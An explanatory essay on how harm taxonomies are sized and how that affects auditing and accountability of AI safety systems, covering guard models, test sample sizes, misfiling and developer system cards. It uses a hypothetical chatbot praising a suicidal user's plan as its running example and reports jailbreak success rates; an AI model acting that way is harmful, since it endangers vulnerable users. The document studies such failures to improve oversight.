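# How Finely Harms Are Categorised and What an AI Safety System Can Be Held Accountable For

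## Harm categories and accountability

A harm taxonomy is a set of named categories of harm, often arranged in levels from broad to narrow. AI developers and online platforms use taxonomies to write their rules, test their products, filter messages and report what they removed. Regulators use them to tell companies which harms to look for. Taxonomies range from a handful of categories to several hundred, and the people who build them disagree about how many is best. The number of categories affects accountability, which roughly means whether anyone outside a company can find out what went wrong and make the company answer for it.

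Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she means to kill herself tonight, and the chatbot replies that this sounds like a brave decision. A reviewer could correctly file the exchange under "unsafe", "self-harm" or "encouraging a user in crisis". If the label is "unsafe", an outsider can ask how many unsafe replies the chatbot gave last month, but the total also counts swear words and pirated song lyrics. If the label is "self-harm", an outsider can ask what the company's rule on suicide is and whether the chatbot breaks it more often than other rules. If the label is "encouraging a user in crisis", an outsider can ask much more specific questions, such as whether the system detected her suicidal intent before it replied, and whether it should have shown a helpline number or handed her over to a person. They can also ask who ran that step and how many earlier cases those people had seen.

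The narrow label has drawbacks. Somebody has to think of it in advance, and a reviewer in a hurry has to choose it over similar labels such as "suicide instructions". If the reviewer chooses the wrong label (a misfiling), the case is left out of the narrow label's count.

Granularity is how finely a taxonomy divides harms. In a taxonomy with levels, "self-harm" would be a parent category, which contains narrower ones, and "encouraging a user in crisis" would be a leaf category, which has no subdivisions. Most long lists also have a catch-all category, such as "other violation", for whatever fits nowhere else.

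### Where categories enter a safety system

The operator, the company that runs a model or platform, limits harm through a safety system consisting of a written policy, tests, classifiers and enforcement steps. Each of these parts uses harm categories, as do public reports, and the lists of categories may differ.

The policy usually comes before the training data. Roblox, a games platform with many young users, sorts violations into 25 categories that run from child exploitation to paid random items. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025) describes how Roblox gave a language model the policy document, with every category and its definition, and had it write prompts meant to provoke violations. Roblox added these prompts to the training data for a guard model, a classifier that labels prompts or responses as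 safe or unsafe, often with a harm category. Prompts made this way are unlikely to cover a harm that the policy omits. A harm in the policy can also be left out later, as in Roblox's public test set, which has no examples for three of the 25 categories, including religious content.

OpenAI's *Moderation* documents a deployed guard model, a classifier that outside developers can use for free. For each text or image, the classifier returns a yes-or-no answer and a score between 0 and 1 in each of 13 categories. OpenAI publishes separate accuracy test figures for each category. In one example, a frame from a war film is flagged for violence, with a score of 0.86, but not for graphic violence, with a score of 0.38. A flag is a record that a classifier or reviewer placed a message or account in a harm category, and a threshold is the score or condition above which a flag leads to action. OpenAI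 leaves the action to the developer, who might filter the content, send it to a human reviewer or intervene with the account. It also warns that it keeps upgrading the underlying model, so developers who set their own thresholds may have to reset them. An upgrade can change which messages cross a threshold even though the category's name stays the same.

Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, counted four notices about "promotion of self-harm" in its public report for the first half of 2025. That number is hard to compare with another company's unless both use the same category, so the European Commission now has platforms use a common reporting template with shared categories.

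### What a category adds to accountability

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Mark Bovens complained that the word "accountability" had become a dustbin for good intentions, and proposed a narrow definition. He defined it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, an audit office, a parliament or a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question and judge the actor, and the actor may face consequences. These can be as formal as a fine or as informal as bad publicity, but they have to be possible.

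Bovens was writing about European public institutions, but the definition is easy to apply to a company, with the operator as actor and a regulator, court or auditor as forum. Bovens holds that transparency is necessary for accountability but not sufficient, because an actor can disclose information without anyone in particular examining it. An operator that publishes a monthly table of flags but takes no questions is therefore not accountable in this sense, even if the table is detailed.

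A category can still help the relationship work, most obviously by supplying a standard. Bovens calls legal accountability the least ambiguous type, because courts judge conduct against detailed legal rules. A regulator judging the chatbot's reply likewise needs a standard, and a written definition of "self-harm" provides one in a way that the word "unsafe" alone mostly doesn't.

Harm categories also determine what gets counted. Olsen, quoted in *Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability*, says that accountability involves establishing facts and assigning responsibility, among other things. Many of the relevant facts about a safety system are frequencies, and nobody can state a frequency without first defining what counts as one case.

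Categories can also help the forum work out whom to ask. Bovens describes a "problem of many hands": so many people contribute to what an organisation does that outsiders cannot tell who did what. Many people contribute to the chatbot's reply, including whoever wrote the policy, chose the test prompts, trained the guard model and set its threshold. If the operator names an owner for each category, the forum knows where to start. This is the weakest of the three contributions, because an operator can have categories without appointing owners for them. Bovens also points out that courts and regulators often avoid the problem by holding the whole organisation liable, without working out which official was at fault. A named owner probably matters more for getting a real explanation and a repair than for imposing a penalty.

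### Four things people call granularity

When someone calls one taxonomy more granular than another, they may mean any of four things.

People who call a taxonomy fine-grained may mean that it has many leaves, the categories at its lowest level. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a benchmark that compares moderation systems, uses 11 categories. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024), by researchers at Stanford, Virginia Tech and other institutions, has 314. A total can mislead, though, because a taxonomy can be detailed about some harms and coarse about others. Waibl and colleagues rejected some existing taxonomies for giving several entries to cyber attacks and only one to assault, drug offences and harassment together.

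Depth, the number of levels, is a separate matter. BELLS-O has one level and AIR 2024 has four. With several levels, an auditor can add up the lowest-level categories to get a total for their parent category, and the operator can split a lowest-level category without interrupting the parent's record over time.

Severity tiers divide one type of harm by how bad it is. OpenAI's classifier separates violence from graphic violence, and harassment from harassment that threatens serious harm. Tiers are mainly useful for deciding how strongly to respond.

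Added attributes record details of a case other than the type of harm, such as the victim or the medium. The European Commission's *API and Schema* page describes the fields of the EU's moderation database, where platforms file their statements of reasons. EU law requires platforms to give these notices to users whose content they restrict. Each statement must include one of 16 categories. The platform can add keywords from a list of nearly 70, some of which pair a harm with a victim ("cyber stalking against women") or a technique (sexual images made with deepfake tools). A separate field records whether the item was text, video, synthetic media or something else.

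Building attributes such as data type into the categories quickly increases the number of leaves in a taxonomy. AIR 2024 gets 72 leaves by combining each way of violating privacy with each type of sensitive data, and another 60 by combining discriminatory activities with 20 protected characteristics. Together, these 132 leaves make up 42 percent of the taxonomy. AIR 2024 acknowledges that firms do not typically try to mitigate each of the 72 privacy violations separately.

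Having many categories does not make their wording precise. *CHILLGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a Chinese-language guard model with 31 leaf categories under five parents. One is "Violating business ethics", and another covers unreliable content that gives users no meaningful help, which would include much of the internet. OpenAI has fewer than half as many categories, but its definition of hate lists eight protected grounds and specifies that abuse aimed at an unprotected group, such as chess players, counts as harassment instead.

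CHILLGuard has no leaf for self-harm, so the chatbot's brave-decision reply would probably be classified under "Endangering the physical or mental health of others". BELLS-O has about a third as many categories, but one of them is Self-Harm. OpenAI has three self-harm categories. Its classifier could flag the user's message for self-harm intent and the chatbot's reply for self-harm instructions, a label that also covers encouragement. Together, the two flags come close to "encouraging a user in crisis", although no single category has that name.

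| Taxonomy | Source | Categories | Levels | Catch-alls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation endpoint | OpenAI | 13 labels (6 broad, 7 narrower) | 2 | None |
| BELLS-O | Waibl and colleagues | 11 | 1 | None |
| EU moderation database | European Commission | 16, plus nearly 70 optional keywords | 1, plus keywords | 2 categories and 1 keyword |
| Roblox policy | Nandwana and colleagues | 25 | 1 | None by name |
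| CHILLGuard | Yu and colleagues | 31 leaves under 5 parents | 2 | 4 |
| AIR 2024 | *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* | 314 leaves under 45, 16 and 4 parents | 4 | At least 1 ("Other Unlawful/Criminal Activities") |

The EU figure dates from a revision of the database on 1 July 2025. Earlier schemes also varied in length. Ai2's *Risks & Harms Taxonomy Resources for Foundation Models* catalogues 26 of them, ranging from lists of three or four risks to a set of 20 tags, including "Other", from an Anthropic testing exercise.

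### How AIR 2024 was built

AIR 2024 bases its taxonomy of AI harms on government and company policies, whereas most such taxonomies start from earlier academic work. The researchers collected eight government policies from the EU, the United States and China, and 16 company policies from nine AI developers. They read every line by hand, avoiding language models for fear of invented content, and extracted each specific harm that a document mentioned. They merged entries that described the same harm in different words, and kept a harm as its own category even if only one document mentioned it. For instance, only Google's policy for its Gemma models restricted use in accounting and in government services, so each of these became a category. The researchers then grouped the 314 specific categories into broader ones by similarity.

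This method ties every leaf to a written rule, so AIR 2024 cannot contain a harm that no company or government had put in writing by 2024. The researchers left out policies they judged too general, including Microsoft's and Amazon's, as well as the separate frameworks developers use to track dangerous capabilities such as help with biological weapons.

The researchers found gaps on both sides of the comparison. No company policy covered the disempowerment of workers, although a White House executive order of October 2023 warned about worker surveillance and worsening job quality. President Trump revoked that order, the only document behind the category, in January 2025. Only Stability AI, which makes image generators, specifically addressed non-consensual nudity. Under harassment, the researchers found 11 distinct leaf categories across all the documents, and no company covered more than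 six.

Governments covered fewer categories than companies did. Their rules tended to be general and often did not address harms as specific as a chatbot promoting self-harm. The EU's AI Act set mandatory requirements for only seven of the 45 third-level categories.

*AIR 2024* concludes that taxonomies should have more categories, and its best argument is that agreement on a broad category can hide disagreement about the specific categories within it. Several companies banned content that celebrates suffering. Cohere's ban covered belittling victims or violent events, Mistral's covered denying atrocities such as the Holocaust, and DeepSeek's and Baidu's covered glorifying wars of aggression. An auditor who checked only the broad category would record the same rule for all four.

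Waibl and colleagues drew the opposite lesson and dismissed taxonomies of more than 50 categories as too granular. Much of this disagreement comes from a difference in purpose. AIR 2024 compares documents, where an extra leaf adds some reading time. BELLS-O tests software, with 100 harmful prompts per category, 30 of them normally written by hand. At that rate, 314 leaves would need 31,400 prompts, while the input test has 1,400, of which 300 are harmless. *AIR 2024* also doesn't treat length as a virtue in itself. It notes that some of the leaves it took from Chinese rules, such as "subverting state power", amount to censorship.

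### The claims to test

The case for finer categories is that they make a safety system easier to audit, appeal against and revise. An auditor can find the category where the system fails. A user who knows which rule the operator applied can argue that it did not fit their case. The operator can then rewrite that rule without changing the others.

There are two objections to finer categories. First, they may divide responsibility. If the user in crisis is 15, the self-harm team and the child safety team can each assume the case belongs to the other. Second, they may hide new harms. A reviewer with 300 named options will tend to choose the nearest one or "other", and either way no one notices that cases of a new kind of harm are accumulating.

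Much of the evidence on both sides comes from online platforms, because their records are public. Platforms mostly judge what users post, while an AI developer must also answer for what its own model writes, so some of the findings may not apply to AI developers.

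## What finer categories let an auditor measure

A safety system is auditable to the extent that an outsider can check the claims its operator makes about it. Suppose an operator claims that its chatbot encourages self-harm in fewer than 1 percent of conversations with users in crisis. To check that, an auditor needs to know what the operator counts as encouragement and how it chose the conversations. The auditor also needs enough conversations to tell a rate of 1 percent from 5 percent. Finer categories help by making the claim more specific, but they also divide the same test prompts among more claims, so the auditor has less evidence about each one.

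### A good total with a bad category in it

Suppose an auditor runs 10,000 test prompts and the chatbot fails 100 of them, an overall failure rate of 1 percent. If 60 of those failures came from the 100 prompts about users in crisis, the failure rate in that category is 60 percent, compared with 0.4 percent on the other 9,900 prompts. An auditor who saw only the overall rate would probably pass the system.

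The overall failure rate also depends on the mix of prompts. If 1,000 of the 10,000 prompts had been crisis prompts, instead of 100, the same chatbot would have failed about 6.4 percent of the time. An operator could therefore improve its overall score by testing fewer crisis conversations, without changing the chatbot. The failure rate within the crisis category would stay at 60 percent.

Real gaps are usually smaller. Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026), in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, studied 1,250 prompts and responses at Microsoft. Trained annotators wrote the prompts to cover four categories (hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence) at four levels of severity. The researchers sent each prompt to GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 with content filtering switched off, and annotators labelled the prompt and the response separately. Overall the models did fairly well, responding less severely than the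 prompt in 89 percent of harmful cases.

The researchers then counted how often a prompt that was harmful in one category drew a response harmful in the same category. This happened for 47 of 189 sexual prompts, or 24.9 percent, compared with 7.3 percent for hate, 8.3 percent for violence and 11.3 percent for self-harm. Pooling all four gives about 12 percent, which is close to the self-harm rate but only about half the rate for sexual content. The gap between sexual content and the other categories held up after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Sexual content also had the highest rate, 27.1 percent, when they ran 600 public prompts through six models, though a language model did the labelling in that test.

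The breakdown stops being informative when a category has too few prompts. In the same data, only 106 harmful prompts fell in the self-harm category, and 12 of them drew harmful responses. The 95 percent confidence interval for that rate runs from about 7 to 19 percent, which is too wide to tell whether the models handle self-harm worse than violence.

### How many tests each category needs

An auditor who sees no failures in *n* tests can only estimate an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of *n* passes in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The auditor sets this chance to 0.05 and solves for *p* to find the highest rate still plausible at 95 percent confidence. For small *p*, the answer is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Three hundred tests without a failure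 show that the failure rate is probably below 1 percent, while 30 show only that it is probably below 10 percent.

The rule applies to each category separately, so an auditor who wants a 1 percent bound on each of 12 categories needs 3,600 prompts. With the 314 leaves of AIR 2024, the taxonomy of company and government policies, the auditor needs 94,200. AIR-Bench 2024, a benchmark that tests models on those leaves, has 5,694 prompts, or about 18 per leaf. The table shows what an auditor could establish at each level of the taxonomy with 5,694 prompts spread evenly across the categories. The last column gives the expected number of false alarms if every category is acceptable and the auditor tests each one at the 5 percent level.

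| Categories at this level | Prompts needed for a 1% bound on each | AIR-Bench prompts per category | Bound on a category with no failures | Expected false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,200 | 1,424 | 0.2% | 0.2 |
| 16 | 4,800 | 356 | 0.8% | 0.8 |
| 45 | 13,500 | 127 | 2.3% | 2.3 |
| 314 | 94,200 | 18 | 15% | 16 |

A model could pass all 18 prompts in a leaf and still plausibly fail 15 percent of the time on that kind of request. AIR-Bench has enough prompts to give useful results for 16 categories and perhaps for 45. At the leaf level, it can reveal severe failures, such as a model that helps with nearly every request, but it can't show that a model is safe on that kind of request.

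It can also miss leaves with high failure rates. Suppose the standard is a failure rate of 1 percent. A leaf that exactly meets the standard will still produce at least one failure in 18 prompts about 17 percent of the time, so a single failure is weak evidence of a violation and the auditor has to wait for two. But a leaf that fails 10 percent of the time will produce fewer than two failures in 45 percent of audits, and the auditor will miss it in those cases.

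The same arithmetic limits BELLS-O, the benchmark of moderation systems with 11 categories. Waibl and colleagues tested 33 systems from 17 developers, and the best caught 93 to 96 percent of harmful content overall. Within one category of 100 prompts, a system that catches 95 has a confidence interval of roughly 89 to 98 percent, so the category scores cannot rank the best systems against each other. Waibl and colleagues ran the content tests five times, which shows how much a system's answers vary between runs. But a system that mishandles an unusual kind of self-harm request will look fine in all five runs if the test set has no such request.

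Categories with equal numbers of prompts can still differ in the quality of their evidence. For ethical reasons, the BELLS-O researchers wrote no Harm to Minors prompts by hand and used extra machine-written ones instead. They left hate speech out of the test of model responses because most of their hate speech prompts were statements, and the replies tended to add little new harm. They also excluded borderline content from every category, so a high score on self-harm shows only that a system recognises plain cases. An auditor interested in ambiguous cries for help would need other prompts.

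Dividing harmful responses by severity leaves even fewer examples in each group than dividing them by type of harm. Of the 1,250 responses that Hu and colleagues labelled, 141 were harmful, with 95 at the lowest severity level, 39 at the middle and 7 at the highest. Across four categories of harm, those seven average fewer than two per category. A general test set will almost always have too few of these severe failures, which auditors care about most, so the auditor has to write prompts aimed specifically at severe harm.

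Test prompts are rarely independent random draws from the conversations the auditor cares about, though everything above assumes they are. An auditor learns much less from eighteen rewordings of one request than from eighteen different requests. Developers also tend to pick hard cases on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model, explains that the company built its main content tests around conversations that earlier models had handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. An auditor can use such a test to check whether a new model is better than the old one, but not to work out how many users got a harmful reply last month.

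The two kinds of measurement can show opposite changes in the same category. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports results for emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor on the hard test conversations. It did better in early measurements of live use, and OpenAI had high statistical confidence in that improvement. An auditor who had only one of these results would have reached an incomplete conclusion.

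### False alarms and how to reduce them

The last column of the table shows a different problem, false alarms. A test at the 5 percent level has a 5 percent chance of flagging a category that is fine, so testing 314 leaves produces about 16 false alarms. The number can be lower with very small samples because failures come in whole numbers. If the auditor waits for two failures in 18 prompts before raising an alarm, the test will still flag about four leaves that are fine. Someone at the company has to investigate each alarm, and the operator can plausibly dismiss a real failure as one of the expected false alarms.

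The bluntest remedy is to demand stronger evidence for each leaf. If the auditor divides the 5 percent threshold by 314, the chance of even one false alarm across the whole taxonomy stays below 5 percent. But this requires more prompts. To show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 percent on all 314 leaves at once, the auditor would need about 870 tests per leaf without a failure, or about 273,000 in total.

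Testing parent categories first takes much less work. If an auditor tests AIR 2024's 45 third-level categories and all of them are fine, about two will raise a false alarm. Each category has about seven leaves, so the auditor then examines about 16 leaves and should expect fewer than one false alarm among them. This second round needs fresh prompts, because otherwise the failures that raised the alarm about the parent would count again as evidence against the leaf.

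A parent's failure rate combines those of its leaves, so it can hide a leaf that fails often, just as the overall rate did. If one leaf fails 20 percent of the time and its six siblings never fail, the parent's failure rate is about 3 percent, and an auditor who tolerates that rate for the parent will never look at the leaf.

An auditor can also keep all the leaves and pool information between them by moving each leaf's estimated failure rate towards its parent's average. The fewer prompts a leaf has, the further its estimate moves. Suppose the parent's average is 2 percent and the auditor gives it the weight of 50 prompts. A leaf with one failure in 18 moves from 5.6 percent to 2.9 percent and no longer looks alarming. A leaf with nine failures in 18 moves from 50 percent to about 15 percent, so it still stands out, although the new figure understates the problem. Statisticians normally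 choose the weight based on how much the leaves differ.

Testing parent categories first seems the sensible default for most of a long taxonomy, but it is a poor choice for harms where even a rare failure is serious. If a leaf covers instructions for suicide or help with a nerve agent, the auditor should probably give it its own 300 prompts, regardless of the results for the rest of its parent category.

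### Misfiling

In a test, the auditor usually knows which category a prompt belongs to, because someone wrote it for that category. Counts from live traffic are different. There a classifier or a reviewer decides the category, and some cases end up in the wrong one. If *n*ᵢ is the true number of cases in category *i*, and P(*j* | *i*) is the probability that a case from *i* gets filed under *j*, then the expected count in category *j* is

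E(*j*) = Σᵢ *n*ᵢ × P(*j* | *i*).

Suppose category A has 1,000 true cases and category B has 100, and reviewers misfile 10 percent of each into the other. B keeps 90 of its own cases and gains 100 from A, so the operator reports 190. A keeps 900 and gains 10, for a reported 910. The total of 1,100 is still correct, but A is 9 percent too low and B is 90 percent too high. More than half of the cases filed under B belong to A. These errors distort small categories most because they receive misfiled cases from larger ones, and narrow categories are mostly small.

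Misfiling also distorts trends. If the true number of cases in B doubles to 200, the reported number rises from 190 to 280, an increase of only 47 percent. If instead A grows by half and B doesn't change, B's reported count still rises by 26 percent, and a company could investigate an increase in B that never happened.

An auditor who knows the misfiling rates can work backwards from the reported counts to the true ones. At a rate of 10 percent, reported counts of 910 and 190 correspond to true counts of 1,000 and 100. But the result is sensitive to the assumed rate. The estimate for B drops to 76 if the auditor assumes 12 percent and rises to 121 at 8 percent. Getting the rate right requires careful reviewers to refile a sample of cases, which they can only do if they have the operator's written definitions.

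Published tests of classifiers suggest that 10 percent is not a pessimistic figure. In *GSPR*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gave several models a list of safety categories and asked them whether each item was safe and, if not, which category it violated. The percentages of correct answers for two OpenAI models on four public data sets were as follows.

| Data set | GPT-5, safe or unsafe | GPT-5, category | o3-mini, safe or unsafe | o3-mini, category |
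|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 90.3 | 72.5 | 92.5 | 80.3 |
| Aegis | 79.4 | 71.2 | 58.5 | 37.9 |
| SafeRLHF | 89.4 | 84.0 | 86.9 | 78.4 |
| BeaverTails | 77.9 | 68.8 | 61.3 | 54.1 |

Every category score is lower than the matching safe-or-unsafe score, by between 5 and 21 points. A newer model doesn't necessarily close the gap. GPT-5.6 Terra correctly labelled 90.6 percent of the WildGuard items as safe or unsafe, almost the same as GPT-5, but picked the right category for only 46.3 percent. If the category scores include safe items, as the set-up suggests, they probably overstate how well the models categorise harms, because the correct category for a safe item is "not applicable", which is easy to pick.

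Some of these errors may come from the data set rather than the models. The data set allows only one correct category per item, so a model that files a threat against a woman under violence is counted as wrong if the data set has it under harassment. OpenAI's moderation classifier avoids this problem by scoring every category separately. Human labels can also be wrong. But an operator's public counts have the same weaknesses, so an auditor shouldn't assume that misfiling is much rarer in practice.

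Developers can reduce misfiling if they train for it. Li and colleagues argue that many guard models learn only to separate safe from unsafe, or learn one fixed list of categories. They trained their own guard model, GSPR, with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good answers. They gave one reward for the right verdict and another for the right category, and no reward if the answer was in the wrong format. They also put the category definitions in the prompt and varied them during training, drawing on 19 taxonomies with 167 policies in total and sometimes adding an "others" category. They report an improvement of more than 45 percent in category accuracy over earlier guard models trained by reinforcement learning. Category accuracy seems to depend a good deal on what developers reward, so an auditor could reasonably ask an operator whether it rewarded correct categories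 during training.

Severity tiers have the same weakness. Hu and colleagues asked GPT-5 to grade their prompts and compared its grades with the human labels. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of real cases found, and runs from 0 to 1. GPT-5 scored 0.87 at telling harmful prompts from safe ones and 0.75 when it also had to get the severity level right. It did far worse on responses. When it flagged a response as harmful, it was right 23 percent of the time. Its accuracy on responses was still 93 percent because most of them were safe.

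GPT-5's errors on responses were also spread unevenly across categories. Violence had the most false flags, often because a response explained something violent without promoting it, while sexual content had the most missed cases. A single misfiling rate for the whole taxonomy, like the 10 percent in the example above, would therefore mislead an auditor, who needs a rate for each pair of categories that people or classifiers tend to confuse.

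Human reviewers disagree too, and they disagree more at finer levels. Two reviewers who choose the same leaf have also chosen the same parent, so raw agreement on leaves can never be higher than agreement on parents. It can be lower, because reviewers who agree on a parent may choose different leaves under it. If an operator publishes only one agreement figure, for "safe or unsafe", an auditor cannot tell from it how reliable the leaf labels are.

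An auditor should also ask how often annotators agreed before anyone discussed the cases. In the Microsoft study, two annotators independently labelled 571 of the 1,250 pairs, then settled their disagreements by consensus with two other reviewers. One of the original annotators labelled the remaining 679 alone, using guidance from those discussions. This is a sensible way to get consistent labels on a budget, but it means that more than half of the labels rest on one person's interpretation of the categories.

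### Fine categories for finding faults

The arithmetic so far favours short lists, but a recent guard model has 2,940 subcategories. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI and the Karunya Institute of Technology and Sciences in India, describes the model, which screens users' prompts before they reach a chatbot. Its developers wrote 46 broad policies, 29 for harmful requests and 17 for harmless ones, and divided them into the subcategories. By their count, earlier open guard models had 9 to 14 categories.

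The developers used the subcategories to decide what training data to make. For each harmful subcategory, they generated harmful prompts and a harmless counterpart to each, with the same topic and much of the same vocabulary. For example, a teenager might ask how to hide cuts from a parent, and a parent might ask how to recognise that a teenager is hiding cuts. A classifier that only reacts to words like "cuts" and "hide" would get one of the two wrong. With a single category for self-harm, the developers could easily have ended up with hundreds of pairs about one topic and none about another. The subcategories let them see which topics were missing and later sort the classifier's mistakes.

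Across seven benchmarks, the smaller HaloGuard model, with 0.8 billion parameters, wrongly flagged an average of 4.3 percent of harmless prompts and missed an average of 9.5 percent of harmful ones. It beat open guard models more than 30 times its size. The developers reviewed the remaining errors and concluded that most of the apparently missed harms were mislabelled in the benchmarks.

This is decent evidence that fine subcategories help developers, but it doesn't isolate their effect. HaloGuard also differs from its rivals in its paired prompts, its coverage of 46 languages and its training against simulated attackers. The developers argue, plausibly, that they could not have built such closely matched pairs without the fine subcategories. A direct test would train the same model on the same number of prompts with, say, 46 categories and no subcategories, and compare it with HaloGuard.

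When HaloGuard runs, its classifier gives each prompt a verdict and one of the broad categories, rather than one of the 2,940 subcategories. That avoids most of the problems of small samples and misfiling. Putting a 1 percent bound on every subcategory would take 882,000 test prompts, and the whole HaloGuard data set, including training data and translations, has about 1.26 million.

Waibl and colleagues wanted to keep the number of categories in BELLS-O manageable. A short list suits a benchmark that compares rates, because estimating a rate takes many cases in each category. A developer looking for a fault, however, can learn from a single case. If the chatbot congratulates one suicidal user, a label like "encouraging a user in crisis" helps the developer find the training examples and the rule involved, even if it's the only such case this year. An auditor can likewise ask to see every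 case in a fine category, and use the parent categories to estimate rates.

### What developers publish

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publish safety results with their new models, and they differ a lot in how finely they break them down.

OpenAI reports the most by category. Its September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra covers its usual content categories and adds six for users under 18: sexual content, eating disorders, age-restricted goods and dangerous activities, emotional reliance, self-harm, and gore. The card also tests a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. It reports those results separately for biological, violent and cybersecurity risks, with 95 percent confidence intervals. These are almost as useful as sample sizes, because a reader can roughly estimate the sample size from the interval. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026),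 an October update, keeps the separate section for users under 18. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, has separate sections on biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities.

In October 2025 OpenAI published scores for two versions of GPT-5, where a higher score means fewer unsafe responses. From the August version to the October version, the score for sexual exploitation rose from 0.785 to 0.910 and the score for threatening harassment rose from 0.653 to 0.706, but the score for extremism fell from 0.933 to 0.925. The breakdown let outsiders ask about that drop, which an average would have hidden. They would need the sample size to judge whether such a small drop was meaningful.

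But the table doesn't give the number of conversations used to test each version. If each version had been tested on its own random sample, about 60 conversations per version would have been enough to show that the improvement on sexual exploitation was real, but OpenAI would have needed about 7,900 per version to show the same for the decline on extremism. Without the number, a reader can't tell whether the model got worse at handling extremism or the difference was due to chance.

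Definitions are even less detailed. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison complained in *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* that the card gave "vanishingly little detail about what that tests beyond high level category names", such as "extremism" and "personal data". He found one-sentence definitions of the two newest categories in a separate document from two weeks earlier. The "mental health" test covered signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, but a reader who saw only the name might well have assumed that it covered depression. The definition also relies on OpenAI's policies to determine what counts as "disallowed content", so an auditor has to read those policies before judging any response.

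Even with good definitions, an outsider can't reliably identify a trend by comparing scores from different OpenAI system cards. OpenAI warns that readers should generally not make such comparisons, because its policies, graders and data sets change. It reruns some older models on the current tests, which helps, but OpenAI chooses which ones.

The summaries of Anthropic's cards vary in how finely they categorise harms. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had regressed in conversations about suicide and self-harm and had room for improvement in some areas of child safety. An outsider can follow up on findings that specific. In July Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 a single verdict across usage policy, user wellbeing, child safety, and bias and integrity, saying that it did about as well as Opus 4.8. In September Anthropic called the results for Claude Mythos 5.1 mixed,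 and said that the model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. "Harmful requests" is a very broad category, so a reader who wants to know which harms got worse has to go to the body of the card.

Anthropic's June summary also shows that a category's result applies only to the set-up tested. The company said it had largely dealt with the self-harm and child safety problems by updating claude.ai's system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives there. A business that builds its own product on the model writes its own system prompt and may not get the benefit. OpenAI ran its main content tests for GPT-6 Astra without such outside safeguards, but kept its protections for minors on for the under-18 tests. Two companies' scores for "self-harm" could therefore measure quite different things.

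Google's model cards are the coarsest on everyday harms. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, from September 2026, has one row for text safety, which covers all of Google's content policies, and one for safety in other languages. Compared with the previous model, text violations fell by 0.4 percentage points and violations in the multilingual test rose by 5.4 points. Google calls the rise a slight regression, but the row doesn't include the starting rate needed to judge that. A rise from 1 percent to 6.4 percent would mean more than six times as many violations, while a rise from 40 percent to 45.4 percent would be modest. The row also doesn't show whether the extra violations were insults or suicide instructions.

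Google used the same format in February in its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, which reports a rise of 0.10 percent in text violations and adds the word "non-egregious". That word gives some information about severity but none about the type of harm.

Google is far more detailed about catastrophic risks. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, on cybersecurity, on harmful manipulation and on loss of control. Most of these sections have their own threat models, outside tests and conclusions. An auditor who wanted to know how Google reached its view on manipulation would have about 15 pages to examine.

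Since each company picks its own categories and tests, outside testers are better placed to compare their models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* runs the same benchmarks on models from many developers and publishes the results by hazard. In November 2026 it estimated that a single jailbreak attempt had a 1.4 percent chance of getting help with chemical weapons from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7 percent chance from Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. Gray Swan keeps the test prompts private so that developers can't train on them, but this means readers have to trust that the prompts match the category's name. Gray Swan also works with OpenAI on some of the tests in OpenAI's own cards. An auditor could ask to see a random sample of the prompts in confidence and sort them into categories without seeing the original labels.

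## Which categories the law requires to be assessed

A company that tests its own product can sort harms however it likes. In a legal audit or assessment, the law usually sets the categories on which someone must reach a conclusion, and the operator is accountable for each of them. Good work on fraud can make up for bad work on self-harm if the auditor reaches a single conclusion on "reducing risk", but not if the auditor has to reach a separate conclusion on each harm.

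Four sets of rules use four different units.

| Rules | What each conclusion covers | Who reaches it | Harms or groups not on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | A legal obligation, such as reducing risks | An outside auditor | The platform must look for "any systemic risks" |
| EU code of practice for AI models | A systemic risk, such as cyber offence | The developer | The developer must look for others |
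| UK Online Safety Act | A kind of illegal content, such as fraud | The operator | One shared category, "other illegal content" |
| New York City hiring law | A group of applicants, such as Black women | An outside auditor | No duty to check, for example, age or disability |

### Four groups of risk in the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online platforms. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34, in the text published by the Council of the EU (2022), requires their operators to identify and assess "any systemic risks" that come from the design or use of their services. They must do this every year, and also before they launch a feature that is likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The assessment has to include four groups of risk:

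- the spread of illegal content
- negative effects on fundamental rights, such as privacy, free expression and the rights of the child
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health and minors, and serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being

Each group contains several harms, and many harms belong to more than one group. A post that encourages a 15-year-old to kill herself could count as a risk to minors, public health and mental well-being, which are all in the fourth group. It could also count as illegal content and as a threat to the rights of the child.

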